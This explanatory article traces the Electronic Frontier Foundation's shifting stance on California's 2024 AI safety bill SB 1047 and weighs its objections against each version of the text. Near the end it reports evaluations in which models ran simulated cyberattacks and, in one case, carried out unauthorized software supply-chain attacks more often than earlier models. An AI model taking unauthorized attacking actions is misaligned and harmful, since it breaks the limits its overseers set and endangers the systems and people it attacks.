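# The Electronic Frontier Foundation and California's AI safety bill SB 1047

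## What was SB 1047, and did EFF oppose it?

SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a 2024 California bill that would have placed safety duties on developers of the largest AI models. Both houses of the legislature passed it in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital civil liberties group, objected to most of what the bill did from March onward, but its formal position in March and June was "support if amended" rather than opposition. In October, after the veto, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2024) wrote that it had "opposed" SB 1047.

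EFF is a San Francisco non-profit that works on privacy, free speech and related issues in technology law. It says it has more than 30,000 donors and members. SB 1047 was a small part of EFF's work in Sacramento in 2024, when it followed nearly 100 state bills on subjects from police face recognition to data brokers.

State Senator Scott Wiener, who represents San Francisco, introduced the bill on February 7, 2024. In California a bill's "sponsors" are outside organisations that promote it, and SB 1047 had three. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund is the advocacy arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had organised a 2023 statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Encode Justice is a youth movement whose founder, Sneha Revanur, was 19 when she testified for the bill. Economic Security California Action was concerned about competition, and complained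 that Amazon, Google and Microsoft controlled access to cloud computing and large models.

Legislators amended the bill ten times between March and August, according to the list of versions in BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047* (2024), a legislative tracking page. Judging EFF's position therefore requires knowing which version it addressed, and three stages of the bill matter most.

### The bill in March, June and August

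*SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), a staff analysis from the Senate Judiciary Committee, the first committee to hear the bill, describes the text of March 20. That version placed duties on developers of "covered models", which were models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations or models whose results on common benchmarks suggested similar performance. Wiener estimated that the largest models of the day used about 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold, so the bill was aimed at the next generation. President Biden's executive order on AI used the same threshold for its reporting rules.

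Developers had to look for a "hazardous capability", meaning that someone could use the model to bring about a disaster that would be significantly harder to cause without it. The bill listed the disasters:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
- at least $500 million of damage from a model acting on its own in ways that would be criminal for a human
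- other threats to public safety of comparable severity

The bill centered on the "positive safety determination", a developer's finding that its model had no hazardous capability and would not come close to having one. Before training a model, the developer had to decide whether it could make that determination. If it could, it certified the finding under penalty of perjury to a new state office, the Frontier Model Division.

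A developer that could not make the determination could usually train the model anyway, and the committee's staff expected most developers to be in that position. Before training, the developer had to secure the model against theft and misuse, be able to stop its operation (a "full shutdown"), and write a safety and security protocol that set out its tests. After training, it ran the tests and tried again to make the determination. If it still could not, it could release the model with reasonable safeguards, unless there remained an unreasonable risk that someone would use the model to cause a "critical harm", the bill's term for a disaster of the kind on the list. A developer that had made a good-faith error in its determination stayed in compliance if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it met the other requirements.

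The Attorney General could have sued for civil penalties of up to 10 percent of the cost of developing the model, not counting labour, for a first violation, and up to 30 percent for later ones. If that cost were $100 million, the maximum penalties would have been $10 million and $30 million.

Two other parts of the March text are relevant to EFF's position. One, a know-your-customer rule, required operators of large computing clusters to identify any customer buying enough computing power to train a covered model, and to keep the records for seven years. The other required the state's Department of Technology to create CalCompute, a public cloud computing cluster that would give researchers and smaller developers access to the kind of hardware that large companies own.

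The California Legislature's *SB1047 California Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an amended text from April, replaced the term "positive safety determination" with "limited duty exemption." The new term described the effect more clearly, since a developer that qualified was exempt from the bill's later requirements.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection removed the exemption in June. In *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis for the June 18 hearing, committee staff wrote that the bill required developers to judge a model before it existed, and that it made little sense to presume very large models were risky and then exempt some of them entirely. The committee's amendments required every developer of a covered model to assess its risks and, from 2028, to get a certificate from an outside auditor before releasing it. Wiener accepted the changes at the hearing.

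The June 5 text already had a second test for coverage, which required that the computing power used in training cost more than $100 million, on top of the 10^26 operations. The committee let the Frontier Model Division adjust the number of operations from 2027, but left the dollar figure to the legislature. The committee also narrowed the full shutdown requirement to copies of a model that the developer controlled. That mattered to developers of open-weight models, who publish a model's trained parameters and cannot switch off copies that other people have downloaded. The penalties of 10 and 30 percent stayed, and the perjury provision was still in the July text.

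Wiener made his largest concessions in August. *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, written for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund by its senior policy counsel, Nathan Calvin, lists the changes. Wiener dropped the penalty of perjury and instead required developers to send the Attorney General a "statement of compliance". He also dropped the Frontier Model Division and gave its main tasks to an existing body, the Government Operations Agency. Instead of giving "reasonable assurance" against critical harms, developers would have to take "reasonable care", the standard in negligence law. The Attorney General could seek civil penalties only where a violation had caused harm or posed an imminent risk to public safety. Earlier versions had applied that limit to injunctions, damages and shutdown orders, but not to civil penalties.

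Calvin worked for a sponsor and had an interest in making the bill look moderate, but the official summaries support his main points. The digests collected in *SB 1047* (2024), a bill page run by the Sacramento non-profit news organisation CalMatters, show the perjury certification and the Division in the July text but not in the August text. Maria Bustamante reported the same two deletions in a summary for a European legal bulletin. Senate staff wrote that the Assembly's amendments "drastically narrow the requirements imposed on developers".

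Some changes made the bill stricter for developers. The final text moved the start of outside audits from 2028 to 2026. It kept the shutdown capability, the know-your-customer rule and the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The California Legislature's enrolled *SB 1047* also required developers to keep an unredacted copy of the safety protocol for as long as the model was available, plus five years, and to show it to the Attorney General.

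In March, the bill called for the state to create a computing cluster called CalCompute. By the end of August, it instead called for a consortium to write a framework for the cluster, and only if a later budget provided the money.

The Assembly passed this version on August 28 by 48 votes to 16, and the Senate agreed to it the next day by 30 to 9. Newsom vetoed it a month later with the Office of the Governor of California's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024).

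| Stage | Main duties and enforcement | EFF's position |
|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Applies above 10^26 operations or at similar performance; positive safety determination under penalty of perjury; Frontier Model Division; penalties of up to 10%, then 30%, of development cost | "Support if amended" (letter of March 26) |
| June 2024 | Adds a training cost above $100 million to the test; no self-exemption; outside audits from 2028; same penalties | "Support if amended" (analysis and hearing of June 18) |
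| August 2024 (final text) | "Reasonable care"; no perjury penalty and no Division; audits from 2026; civil penalties only for harm or imminent risk | "Opposed", in a post of October 2024 |

### From "support if amended" to "opposed"

A group that lobbies in Sacramento can register a conditional position on a bill instead of plain support or opposition. "Support if amended" means the group does not support the bill as written but would if legislators made the changes it names. "Oppose unless amended" means the group opposes the bill but would drop its opposition in return for changes.

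Hayley Tsukayama, EFF's associate director of legislative activism, chose the first of these in a March 26 letter to Senator Tom Umberg, chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee. The heading of the letter, the Electronic Frontier Foundation's *S.B. 1047* (2024), includes "As amended 3/26/24", though the version then in print was from March 20. Tsukayama wrote that EFF "cannot support the bill as written" and asked legislators to amend it "to focus on the creation of CalCompute". Her complaints about the rest of the bill ranged from vague definitions to the privacy of cloud customers.

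EFF was asking for a very large amendment. Staff of the Senate Judiciary Committee divided the bill into six elements: the safety duties on developers, the know-your-customer rule, the pricing rules, enforcement together with whistleblower protection, the Frontier Model Division, and CalCompute. EFF wanted Wiener to reduce the bill to the last of these, the public computing proposal. That would have removed the duties on developers, which the staff called the bill's "central focus", and the Frontier Model Division, which was to oversee them.

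Although EFF was listed as "support if amended," its position in March was close to opposition in substance. It largely agreed with the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group that registered as an opponent, about which parts of SB 1047 should become law. Both groups praised CalCompute and attacked the safety duties.

The label still kept EFF off the list of opponents. It also suited a group that was in talks with the bill's sponsors, whom Tsukayama thanked in closing for their "open and ongoing" discussions.

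The committee staff's lists of supporters and opponents for the April 2 hearing do not include EFF. Little can be concluded from this. The staff finished their analysis on March 29, three days after the date on Tsukayama's letter, so the letter may have arrived too late. They also listed organisations only as supporters or opponents, so they may have had no category for it.

In the analysis for the June 18 hearing, staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed two groups under "Support If Amended", EFF and Oakland Privacy. EFF could instead have registered as "Oppose Unless Amended", a heading on the same page that lists two trade associations, BSA the Software Alliance and California Life Sciences.

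At the committee hearing, each side had two main witnesses, with two minutes apiece, and everyone else could give only a name, an organisation and a position. According to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2024), the chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, called up the supporters first and later asked for "anyone else in opposition". Representatives of several business groups came forward. Dani Kando-Kaiser then spoke for EFF in the same queue, but stated its position as "support if amended" and thanked Wiener for the conversation. Bauer-Kahan remarked, "Threw me off there, EFF", and the next speaker opposed the bill.

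What Kando-Kaiser said for the record matched EFF's written position, and it is a better guide to where EFF stood than the choice of the opponents' queue. A lobbyist whose position was "support if amended" could have spoken among the supporters. CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Judiciary* (2024) shows a representative of BART, the Bay Area's rail system, doing so on an unrelated bill two weeks later. But the choice of queue is weak evidence, because a union representative at the June 18 hearing announced her support for SB 1047 from the opponents' queue too, after trying to be in two places at once.

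The word "opposed" comes from EFF's review of the legislative session, written after the veto. EFF counted SB 1047 among "four dangerous bills" whose defeat it welcomed. It wrote that it had had concerns about the bill "from the beginning" and still had them about the final version, but that it had supported parts of the bill, including CalCompute. EFF did not mention "support if amended" in the review, so a reader who saw only this post would assume it had been on the opponents' list all along.

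Senate staff prepared a last analysis on October 10, with positions verified as of October 7. The copy on CalMatters' bill page names more than a hundred opponents, but EFF is not listed among them or among the supporters. Its absence should not carry too much weight either, because the analysis has no heading for conditional positions, Oakland Privacy has also disappeared from it, and the Los Angeles Area Chamber of Commerce appears on both sides.

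EFF went from "support if amended" to "opposed" sometime between the June hearing and the October post. The exact date is not established, and there may have been no formal change. A group can fairly say afterwards that it opposed a bill if its condition for support was not met, and EFF's was not. The August amendments removed the perjury penalty, which Tsukayama had objected to in March, but left the safety duties in place. The one part of SB 1047 that EFF had asked legislators to keep ended up weaker.

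## What were EFF's objections, and how well do they hold up?

EFF set out its objections in Tsukayama's letter of March 26 and repeated some of them in its October post. Most of them fit the March text better than the bill the legislature passed. Wiener removed the perjury penalty and some of the vaguest wording, and the $100 million cost threshold dealt with most of the worry about small developers. EFF's concerns about customer records and one open-ended definition still applied in August. Its charge that the bill addressed speculative dangers was reasonable in 2024, but for cyberattacks it is much weaker in late 2026.

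### Vague definitions

The March version required developers to report every "artificial intelligence safety incident" to the state within 72 hours. These incidents included a model engaging on its own in "a sustained sequence of unsafe behavior". EFF pointed out that the bill defined neither "sustained sequence" nor "unsafe behavior". A developer would have had trouble knowing when the 72 hours began. EFF also wondered why the definition left out unsafe behaviour that a user had asked for. The same list partly addressed this by separately covering unauthorised use of a hazardous capability.

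EFF's other example was the last item in the bill's list of disasters, a catch-all for other threats "of comparable severity" to the named ones. EFF asked who would decide what was comparable, by what metric and with whose input.

Staff of the California Senate Judiciary Committee had similar concerns about the bill's wording. They called the language on developers' obligations "arguably overly vague" and noted that "reasonable" appeared in so many definitions and standards that the bill might be hard to interpret. Wiener replied that some of the language was deliberately open because nobody could yet specify all the right guidelines for a changing field, but he agreed to keep working on the wording.

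By June, the definition of an incident no longer included "sustained sequence" or "unsafe", and an event had to demonstrably increase the risk of a critical harm to qualify. The final text kept "comparable severity" and changed only "threats" to "grave harms" in that provision.

The best defence of the surviving phrase is that the rest of the list shows how severe a harm had to be. A court would have had to compare the harm with mass casualties or $500 million of damage, which would have excluded most complaints about AI. But developers would also have had to assess, before release, whether a model could cause a critical harm, and it is hard to test for a harm that nobody has named. EFF was right about this phrase, although it was a marginal part of the definition.

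### Criminal penalties for wrong predictions

EFF wrote that asking developers to assess the risks of their systems "is good practice and should be standard". But it objected to criminal penalties for developers whose positive safety determinations turned out to be wrong, calling this a harsh punishment for failing to predict the future.

EFF mistakenly described the bill's criminal penalty as one for being wrong. The penalty was for perjury, and Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) explains that a California prosecutor must show that the defendant willfully stated that something was true while knowing it was false. A developer that honestly but mistakenly believed its model was safe would not have committed the crime. Wiener likewise told critics in the technology industry that incorrect predictions about a model's performance were not perjury. Prosecutors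 also rarely bring perjury charges, because intent is difficult to prove. There was still some reason for concern, since an ambitious prosecutor could have used even a weak charge against a company.

EFF's objection to the 30-day provision for good-faith errors holds up better. It warned that problems with a model "may not present themselves that quickly". The 30 days ran from the end of training, not from release, so a developer that learned of a danger from its users six months later would have missed the deadline. The provision was also narrower than EFF suggested in its letter. In the April text from the California Legislature, it appears only in the subdivision on determinations made before training, so a developer that tested its finished model and then reached the wrong conclusion would have had no equivalent grace period.

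Another rule gave such a developer some protection: it kept its full obligations only if it had relied on an "unreasonable" determination. A determination was unreasonable if the developer ignored foreseeable risks, and a risk was foreseeable if another developer of a comparable model, or one of several official and standards bodies, had identified it by the time of release. This suggests that a developer surprised by a new danger would not have broken the law, but the bill did not state this directly.

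Later amendments fully resolved this objection. The June amendments abolished the self-exemption, so there was no longer a determination to get wrong, and the August amendments replaced the perjury penalty with ordinary civil liability for lying to the government. Brookings thought dropping the perjury penalty might make little difference because perjury convictions are so rare.

### Phishing emails and weapons

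EFF also argued that developers cannot control what people do with a model after its release. Tsukayama supported this by quoting Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor at length. Their essay *AI safety is not a model property*, published on AI Snake Oil, considers whether a developer could make a language model that refuses to help with phishing, the use of emails to trick people into giving up passwords or installing malicious software.

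In a typical phishing email, the criminal tells the recipient that a deadline is close and asks them to click on a link. The malicious part is the web page or attachment, which the criminal never has to show to the model. A criminal and a marketing department can therefore make the same request, so a developer could make the model refuse every phishing email only by making it refuse to write emails at all.

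This is a good argument about phishing, but SB 1047 was not aimed at phishing. The March text covered harms that would be "significantly more difficult to cause" without a large model, and criminals wrote phishing emails long before language models existed. Under the more specific final text, the model had to conduct an attack on critical infrastructure or give precise instructions for one, and the attack had to cause mass casualties or $500 million of damage.

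Narayanan and Kapoor extend their argument to biological weapons. They write that information on making pathogens is already on the internet, and that the hard parts are obtaining materials, growing cultures in a laboratory and spreading the pathogen. Most of the questions a terrorist would ask concern ordinary biology, so a model that could never help one would have to refuse all questions about bioengineering.

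The final bill addressed part of this argument by excluding harms from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. The rest depends on how much legitimate use is lost when a model refuses requests. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this in a footnote on sexual images. A model cannot detect whether the person in a nude image has consented, but they think it is worthwhile for developers to block all nudity, because this prevents much less legitimate use than refusing to help with email would. Far fewer people need help growing a dangerous pathogen or attacking the controls of a power station than need help with an email. Some of them are legitimate researchers and security testers, whose work refusals would hinder, but a developer could give them access after checking who they are.

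The bill also did not require developers to put every safeguard inside the model. It called for "appropriate safeguards", which could have included watching for suspicious accounts. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves recommend such monitoring and consider it much easier than building safety into a model.

They also want outside experts to test models for early warning of new dangers, such as a model that can automate a complex cyberattack from start to finish. SB 1047's testing rules had a similar purpose. They add that developers have little incentive to look hard for such abilities, because a developer that found one might have no way to remove it. EFF quoted the part of the essay that counts against the bill, but other parts support mandatory testing.

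*AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (Cullen, 2024), a reply to the essay, argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system around it, and that blanket rules in either direction do not help. That seems right for SB 1047. The phishing example shows that no developer can guarantee that a model is harmless in every use, but not that tests for a few extreme capabilities are pointless.

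### Customer records and shutdowns

EFF is best known for its work on privacy, and here its objection holds up better. When the know-your-customer rule applied, the company operating the computing cluster had to record:

- who the customer was, and the business purpose
- how the customer paid, including card, account or cryptocurrency wallet numbers
- an email address and telephone number
- the internet addresses the customer connected from, with the date and time of each access

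The company had to keep the records for seven years and provide them to the Frontier Model Division or the Attorney General on request. It also had to be able to carry out a full shutdown in an emergency. EFF complained that the bill did not make clear how officials could demand records or a shutdown, and that this "opens the door to troublesome government control" over models with lawful uses.

The main reply is that the rule would have affected very few people. The smallest cluster it covered could perform 10^20 operations per second, so even at full theoretical speed it would need nearly 12 days to reach the 10^26 operations of a covered model. Encode Justice, one of the bill's sponsors, put the cost of developing such a model at $100 million or more. Customers who train models at this scale are mostly companies, not private individuals. Wiener said the rule was meant to keep malicious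 actors and hostile states from training dangerous models on rented computers.

But the bill was unclear, as EFF said, about which records operators had to hand over. It required them to provide "appropriate records of actions taken under this section" on request, which could mean customers' details or only proof that the operator had checked them. Staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection took it to include customers' details. The bill did not require a warrant or court order for the request.

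The bill let courts order a shutdown after harm or when a threat was imminent, but it did not specify who else could order one. The April text also required the Frontier Model Division to issue guidance on what the Governor could order in response to AI after declaring a state of emergency. EFF's worry about state control therefore had some basis, although the bill did not give officials a general power to shut down models they disliked.

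The August amendments made only modest changes. They removed the Division, so only the Attorney General could request the records. The final text let operators limit the personal information they collected, for example by asking a corporate customer for company contact details instead of an employee's. The seven-year rule stayed. The shutdown duty now covered any computing resources a customer was using to train or operate models, and it no longer mentioned an emergency. EFF's March complaint would still have been fair in September.

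### Compliance costs and CalCompute

EFF feared that hardly anyone would understand how to comply with SB 1047, and that only the richest companies could therefore operate under it. Wiener answered that the bill applied only to a handful of developers whose models cost more than $100 million, and that nearly all startups would have no new duties.

This answer was weaker in March because the bill did not yet include the $100 million cost threshold. As computing became cheaper and training more efficient, smaller companies could have come under the bill. Wiener had added the threshold by June, which solved most of this problem. A company that further trained someone else's covered model would have been responsible for the result only if it used a large amount of computing power and, in the final version, spent more than $10 million.

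After that, most of the compliance costs would have fallen on the rich companies that EFF thought would benefit. The bill could still have had indirect effects. A startup growing towards the threshold would have had to prepare to pay for audits and legal advice that its larger rivals could more easily afford, and a large developer might have restricted access to its models to protect itself. These effects are plausible but much smaller than the one EFF described.

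EFF's own remedy for the power of large companies was CalCompute, the public computing cluster. EFF argued that a public alternative would let California set high standards for reducing harm and protecting privacy, and would help people who could not afford to compete in AI. Its support was conditional on the state paying for the whole project and on the cluster not depending on the companies it was meant to compete with, whether through contracts or "other secretive agreements".

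There was good evidence for the underlying problem. The Senate committee's staff quoted a Washington Post report that Meta aimed to acquire 350,000 graphics processors, the chips used for AI, while Stanford's Natural Language Processing Group had 68. EFF's concern about independence was also well founded, because the March text allowed the Department of Technology to accept private donations for CalCompute. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that supported SB 1047 because of catastrophic risks, also warned that big technology companies could gain influence by paying for CalCompute.

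The final bill required a public description of any proposed partnerships and contracts with outside companies, which addressed EFF's objection about secrecy. But it still allowed private donations if the University of California hosted the cluster, and it provided no money. EFF did not estimate what full funding would cost, so it is hard to judge whether its version of CalCompute was realistic.

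EFF had also asked for safeguards against "industry capture", in which companies come to control the body that regulates them. The final bill partly addressed this by giving a nine-member board the power to approve regulations. Board members could not have a financial interest in a regulated company, although one seat was for someone from the AI industry.

### The "shaky self-certification mechanism"

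In October the Electronic Frontier Foundation wrote that the bill "was built on a shaky self-certification mechanism" and that it still had this concern about the final version. The phrase describes the positive safety determination in the March text well. The Future of Life Institute, which supported the bill, also told the Senate committee that big technology companies should not be "grading their own homework" and asked for independent audits.

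By October the description was out of date. The bill had not let developers exempt themselves since June, and the final version required an independent audit every year from 2026. But a good deal of self-reporting remained. The developer would write its own safety protocol, choose its own tests and judge whether its model could cause a critical harm. Each year a senior officer would sign a statement of compliance describing the harms the model might cause and how the officer had checked that the company was following the law. The developer would also have to report its own safety incidents.

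The audits were weaker than those the Assembly committee had proposed in June, which would have required a developer to get a certificate from a state-accredited auditor before releasing a model. In the final text, the developer hired its own auditor once a year, the state did not accredit auditors, and the developer could release a model without waiting for the audit. The state's binding audit rules were not due until January 2027, a year after the audits were to begin. The Attorney General could read the full audit report, and the public would get a redacted copy.

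Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who supported the bill, wrote in *Guide to SB 1047* that transparency was the main thing the bill added to existing law. On this view, self-reporting was useful because developers would have to publish their plans and test results, which outsiders could then check and criticise. EFF did not explain in October why the audits and publication rules were not enough. Its complaint about self-certification is also hard to reconcile with its fear of state control, because the obvious alternative is a regulator with more power to inspect companies and block releases.

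### Speculative harms and present harms

EFF argued in both documents that a focus on catastrophe "pulls attention away from AI-enabled harms that are directly before us". In October it added the word "speculative" and gave the example of "machines going rogue and taking over the world".

That example does not match the bill's list of critical harms. The list included mass-casualty weapons and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, which people might carry out with a model's help. The entry closest to a rogue machine covered a model that acted with limited human oversight and did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. The act had to cause mass casualties or $500 million of damage, which is far short of taking over the world. EFF did mention attacks on critical infrastructure in the same paragraph, but its example reflected what worried many of the bill's supporters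 more than what the bill covered. Staff of the Assembly committee opened their analysis with a letter from AI company employees that warned of "human extinction".

In 2024 "speculative" was a fair word even for the cyberattacks. Wiener himself said that existing models did not yet have hazardous capabilities, only warning signs that larger ones might. The word no longer fits cyberattacks. In spring 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, in 3 of 10 attempts. A newer version also broke into a simulated industrial control system, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

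AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of the cyber tasks that leading models could reliably complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. But AISI notes that its simulated networks are easier to attack than a well-defended real one, because they have no active defenders or defensive tools and a model is not penalized for setting off alerts. Tests on real products show smaller but still large gains. The security company Irregular reported in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model succeeded on 39 percent of hard challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 17 percent for an earlier OpenAI model. Neither solved any challenge in the top category. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out that the model had reached its "Critical" level for cybersecurity.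 A model at that level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on them when given only a general goal.

Attackers had begun using language models before EFF wrote its October post. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay cites a blog post about efforts by Microsoft and OpenAI to detect and disrupt hacking groups' use of these models.

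It is therefore no longer fair to call AI models' ability to carry out cyberattacks "speculative". But most of this evidence comes from tests, and it does not show that an AI-assisted attack on critical infrastructure has reached the bill's threshold of mass casualties or $500 million of damage. Narayanan and Kapoor's view that defences against misuse belong mainly outside the model also gives some support to EFF's general approach. For example, an email scanner can stop a phishing email whether a person or a model wrote it.

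AISI reported in September 2026 that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorized attacks on the software supply chain more often than OpenAI's previous models. This early evidence is a reason to take the bill's entry on autonomous crime seriously, but it does not suggest that a takeover is likely.

The cyber results don't settle whether AI could help someone cause mass casualties with weapons. A model can carry out a cyberattack entirely on computers, while someone making a biological weapon still needs materials, equipment and laboratory skill. Progress in hacking is little evidence of how much AI helps with those steps.

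EFF's claim that attention to this danger distracts legislators from other problems could be true even if the danger is real. But EFF gave no evidence that this had happened, and the 2024 session is a poor example. The legislature sent the Governor 38 AI bills that year, on subjects including deepfake nudes, AI clones of celebrities and election tampering, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2024). EFF's October post discusses two of the bills on election deepfakes, both of which became law. EFF opposed them as likely violations of the First Amendment, so it objected to how legislators had dealt with a present harm, not to their ignoring it.

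Legislators might have passed more or better bills if SB 1047 had not taken up so much time and publicity, so the number they passed cannot show whether it displaced other work. But the burden is on EFF to show that this happened, and the record of that session contains little evidence of it.

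## Who argued from free speech and open source, and who else took sides?

EFF did not use the free-speech or open-source argument against SB 1047. It mentioned neither the First Amendment nor open-source developers in its March letter or when it discussed the bill in October. Its closest points were its March remark that developers "cannot control the actions of the people who use their models" and its worry about officials shutting down models that had lawful uses. No known EFF statement on SB 1047 goes further. Chamber of Progress made the free-speech argument against the bill, while Meta, Mozilla and several prominent AI researchers argued that it would harm open-source development.

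EFF's silence is surprising, because it had signed a letter making both arguments the day before it wrote to Sacramento. The letter, sent on March 25, was addressed to the US Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo, whose department was reportedly considering export controls on AI models. The R Street Institute's *Groups Tell NTIA to Seek Diverse Agency Input for AI Consultation* lists EFF, Mozilla and Chamber of Progress among the signers. They warned that heavy restrictions on publishing model weights, a model's trained parameters, "may unconstitutionally hinder scientific dialogue", and cited court decisions in a footnote that treated computer code as speech. The letter appears in the R Street Institute's *Openness and Transparency in AI Provide Significant Benefits for Society* (2024).

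The signers also asked the government to find measures of risk that did not depend only on computing power. Computing power was the main test in SB 1047's March text, so EFF could have made the same point to the state legislature, but it did not, and the reason is unclear.

### The argument that code is speech

EFF helped create this argument in the 1990s. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, had written an encryption program called Snuffle. Export rules required him to get a licence before sharing it, and the State Department refused permission for both the program and his paper describing it. EFF represented him in the case that became *Bernstein v. Department of Justice*.

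In the Lawfare article *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (2024), law professor Alan Rozenshtein describes what followed. A district court held that Snuffle's source code, the text a programmer writes, was protected speech. A Ninth Circuit panel agreed, reasoning that cryptographers use source code to explain ideas to each other much as mathematicians use equations. The panel said it was not deciding about object code, the version a computer runs. The full court then withdrew the panel's opinion to rehear the case, but the dispute ended before it could rule.

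*Bernstein* is therefore not a binding precedent, although other courts adopted its reasoning. In 2000 the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code. A year later the Second Circuit accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but upheld an order against distributing it, because the order was aimed at what the program did.

Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* calls the bill an "unconstitutional prior restraint" on code, meaning a government rule or order that stops speech before it happens. The group cited two Supreme Court cases, *Reno v. ACLU*, which concerned indecent material on the internet, and *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association*, which concerned violent video games. In both cases the Court protected things that people read, watch or play. It did not decide whether code itself is speech, so the cases support the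 group's claim less than it suggested.

The free speech argument is weak against a duty to test, because a developer that must check whether its model can help with a cyberattack can still publish what it likes about the model. The First Amendment also limits what the government can force people to say, so the bill's requirement to publish a safety protocol might have led to a separate challenge.

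The bill's limit on release is a more serious problem. SB 1047 would have prohibited developers from making a model available if it posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. For a developer of open-weight models, that meant a ban on publishing a file. Rozenshtein argues that such a file is generally not speech. A model's weights are a list of billions of numbers that even a skilled engineer cannot understand by reading. They work as instructions to a machine, so they are more like object code than source code.

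Rozenshtein allows for exceptions. A ban on distributing weights might violate the rights of people who want to use the model, just as a ban on selling a video game would violate the rights of players, though most people use AI models through the cloud without needing the weights. The First Amendment would also apply if someone published weights to protest regulation, but the government could still win if it had an important reason unrelated to suppressing speech and restricted no more speech than necessary. Rozenshtein says he generally supports open models, so his legal conclusion did not suit his policy views.

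Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, also conclude that the First Amendment probably does not protect weights. Even if it did, they write, courts would probably allow the government to require approval before a developer releases a model, provided the process had proper procedural safeguards. A ban on publishing AI research would be much harder to defend. They acknowledge that the constitutional status of AI software is unsettled. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to restrict AI development.

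SB 1047 did not restrict research papers, and its final version did not require government approval or an auditor's certificate before a model's release. A free-speech challenge to the whole bill would probably have failed, although an open-weight developer barred from releasing a particular model would have had a better case.

### The election deepfake laws

Among that year's AI bills, EFF made its First Amendment argument against the two election deepfake laws. AB 2655 required large online platforms to remove or label deceptive election deepfakes. According to KQED, a San Francisco public broadcaster, platforms had to do so within 72 hours of a user's report. AB 2839 banned people from distributing such material around elections. EFF objected that AB 2839 would punish websites and newspapers for passing on a deepfake someone else had made, even if they did not know it was fake.

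EFF was largely right about how these laws would fare. A federal judge suspended AB 2839 less than a month after Newsom signed it, and the court later held the whole law unconstitutional in *Kohls v. Bonta*. It accepted that California had a compelling interest in protecting elections, but found that the law was too vague and was not the least restrictive way to protect them. In August 2025 the same judge ruled against AB 2655 for the other reason EFF had given, that it conflicted with Section 230, the federal law that shields platforms from liability for what their users post. He did not decide whether AB 2655 violated free speech.

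These rulings are a poor guide to how SB 1047 would have done in court. The deepfake laws restricted messages because of their content, so the judge applied the strictest constitutional test to AB 2839. SB 1047 was about what a model could be used to do, regardless of the opinions it expressed. This difference may explain why EFF argued from free speech on the deepfake laws but not on SB 1047, though EFF has not said so.

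EFF has since made a different First Amendment argument about AI. In June 2026, EFF staff members Noble and McSherry (2026) wrote in *AI Regulation Should Be Rational, Not Retaliatory* that the Pentagon had unlawfully punished Anthropic for refusing to let its models be used for autonomous weapons and domestic spying. Their argument is about retaliation against a company for its public stance and does not depend on whether code is speech.

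### Shutdowns and modified copies

Developers of open-weight models worried mainly that SB 1047 would require them to be able to shut down copies they had given away, and that it would make them responsible for what other people did to those copies.

The June amendments mostly fixed the first problem by limiting the shutdown duty to copies the developer controlled. Until then, a "full shutdown" included all copies and derivatives of a model on computers held by the developer or a computing cluster operator. Some licensed copies were exempt, but the California Chamber of Commerce called the exemption "unnecessarily difficult to interpret". After the change, staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that the open-source community could "rest easy", because the models people downloaded would not contain a permanent kill switch.

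The second, harder problem was responsibility for fine-tuned copies. Under the June text, the original developer remained responsible for a copy unless someone used at least 3 × 10^25 operations to fine-tune it. The copy then became a new covered model, and whoever had fine-tuned it became its developer. That threshold was 30 percent of the 10^26 operations that made an original model subject to the bill.

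The committee's staff doubted that any developer could guarantee a model's safety through that much further training. They noted that, according to leaked specifications, OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on about 13 trillion tokens, the fragments of words that language models process. They compared this with OpenAI's guidance, which suggested that a model's behaviour starts to change after 50 to 100 fine-tuning examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens, which is one token for every 65 million in the original training.

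The gap looks even larger under the bill's threshold. Suppose a developer trained a model on 13 trillion tokens using exactly 10^26 operations, and that fine-tuning takes the same number of operations per token. Someone else could then fine-tune the model on almost 3.9 trillion tokens before taking over responsibility for it. That is nearly 20 million times the amount at which its behaviour starts to change.

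The staff warned that the leaked figure might be unreliable. A change in behaviour is also not necessarily dangerous, since 100 examples might only teach a model to write in a certain style. But they were basically right that a small amount of fine-tuning can matter, and that a developer that has published its weights cannot see who is fine-tuning them.

A much lower threshold would have made hobbyists and small companies responsible for models they had barely changed. The committee left the question to the Frontier Model Division. The $10 million cost test in the final bill protected small companies, but it left the original developer responsible for any cheaper fine-tuning.

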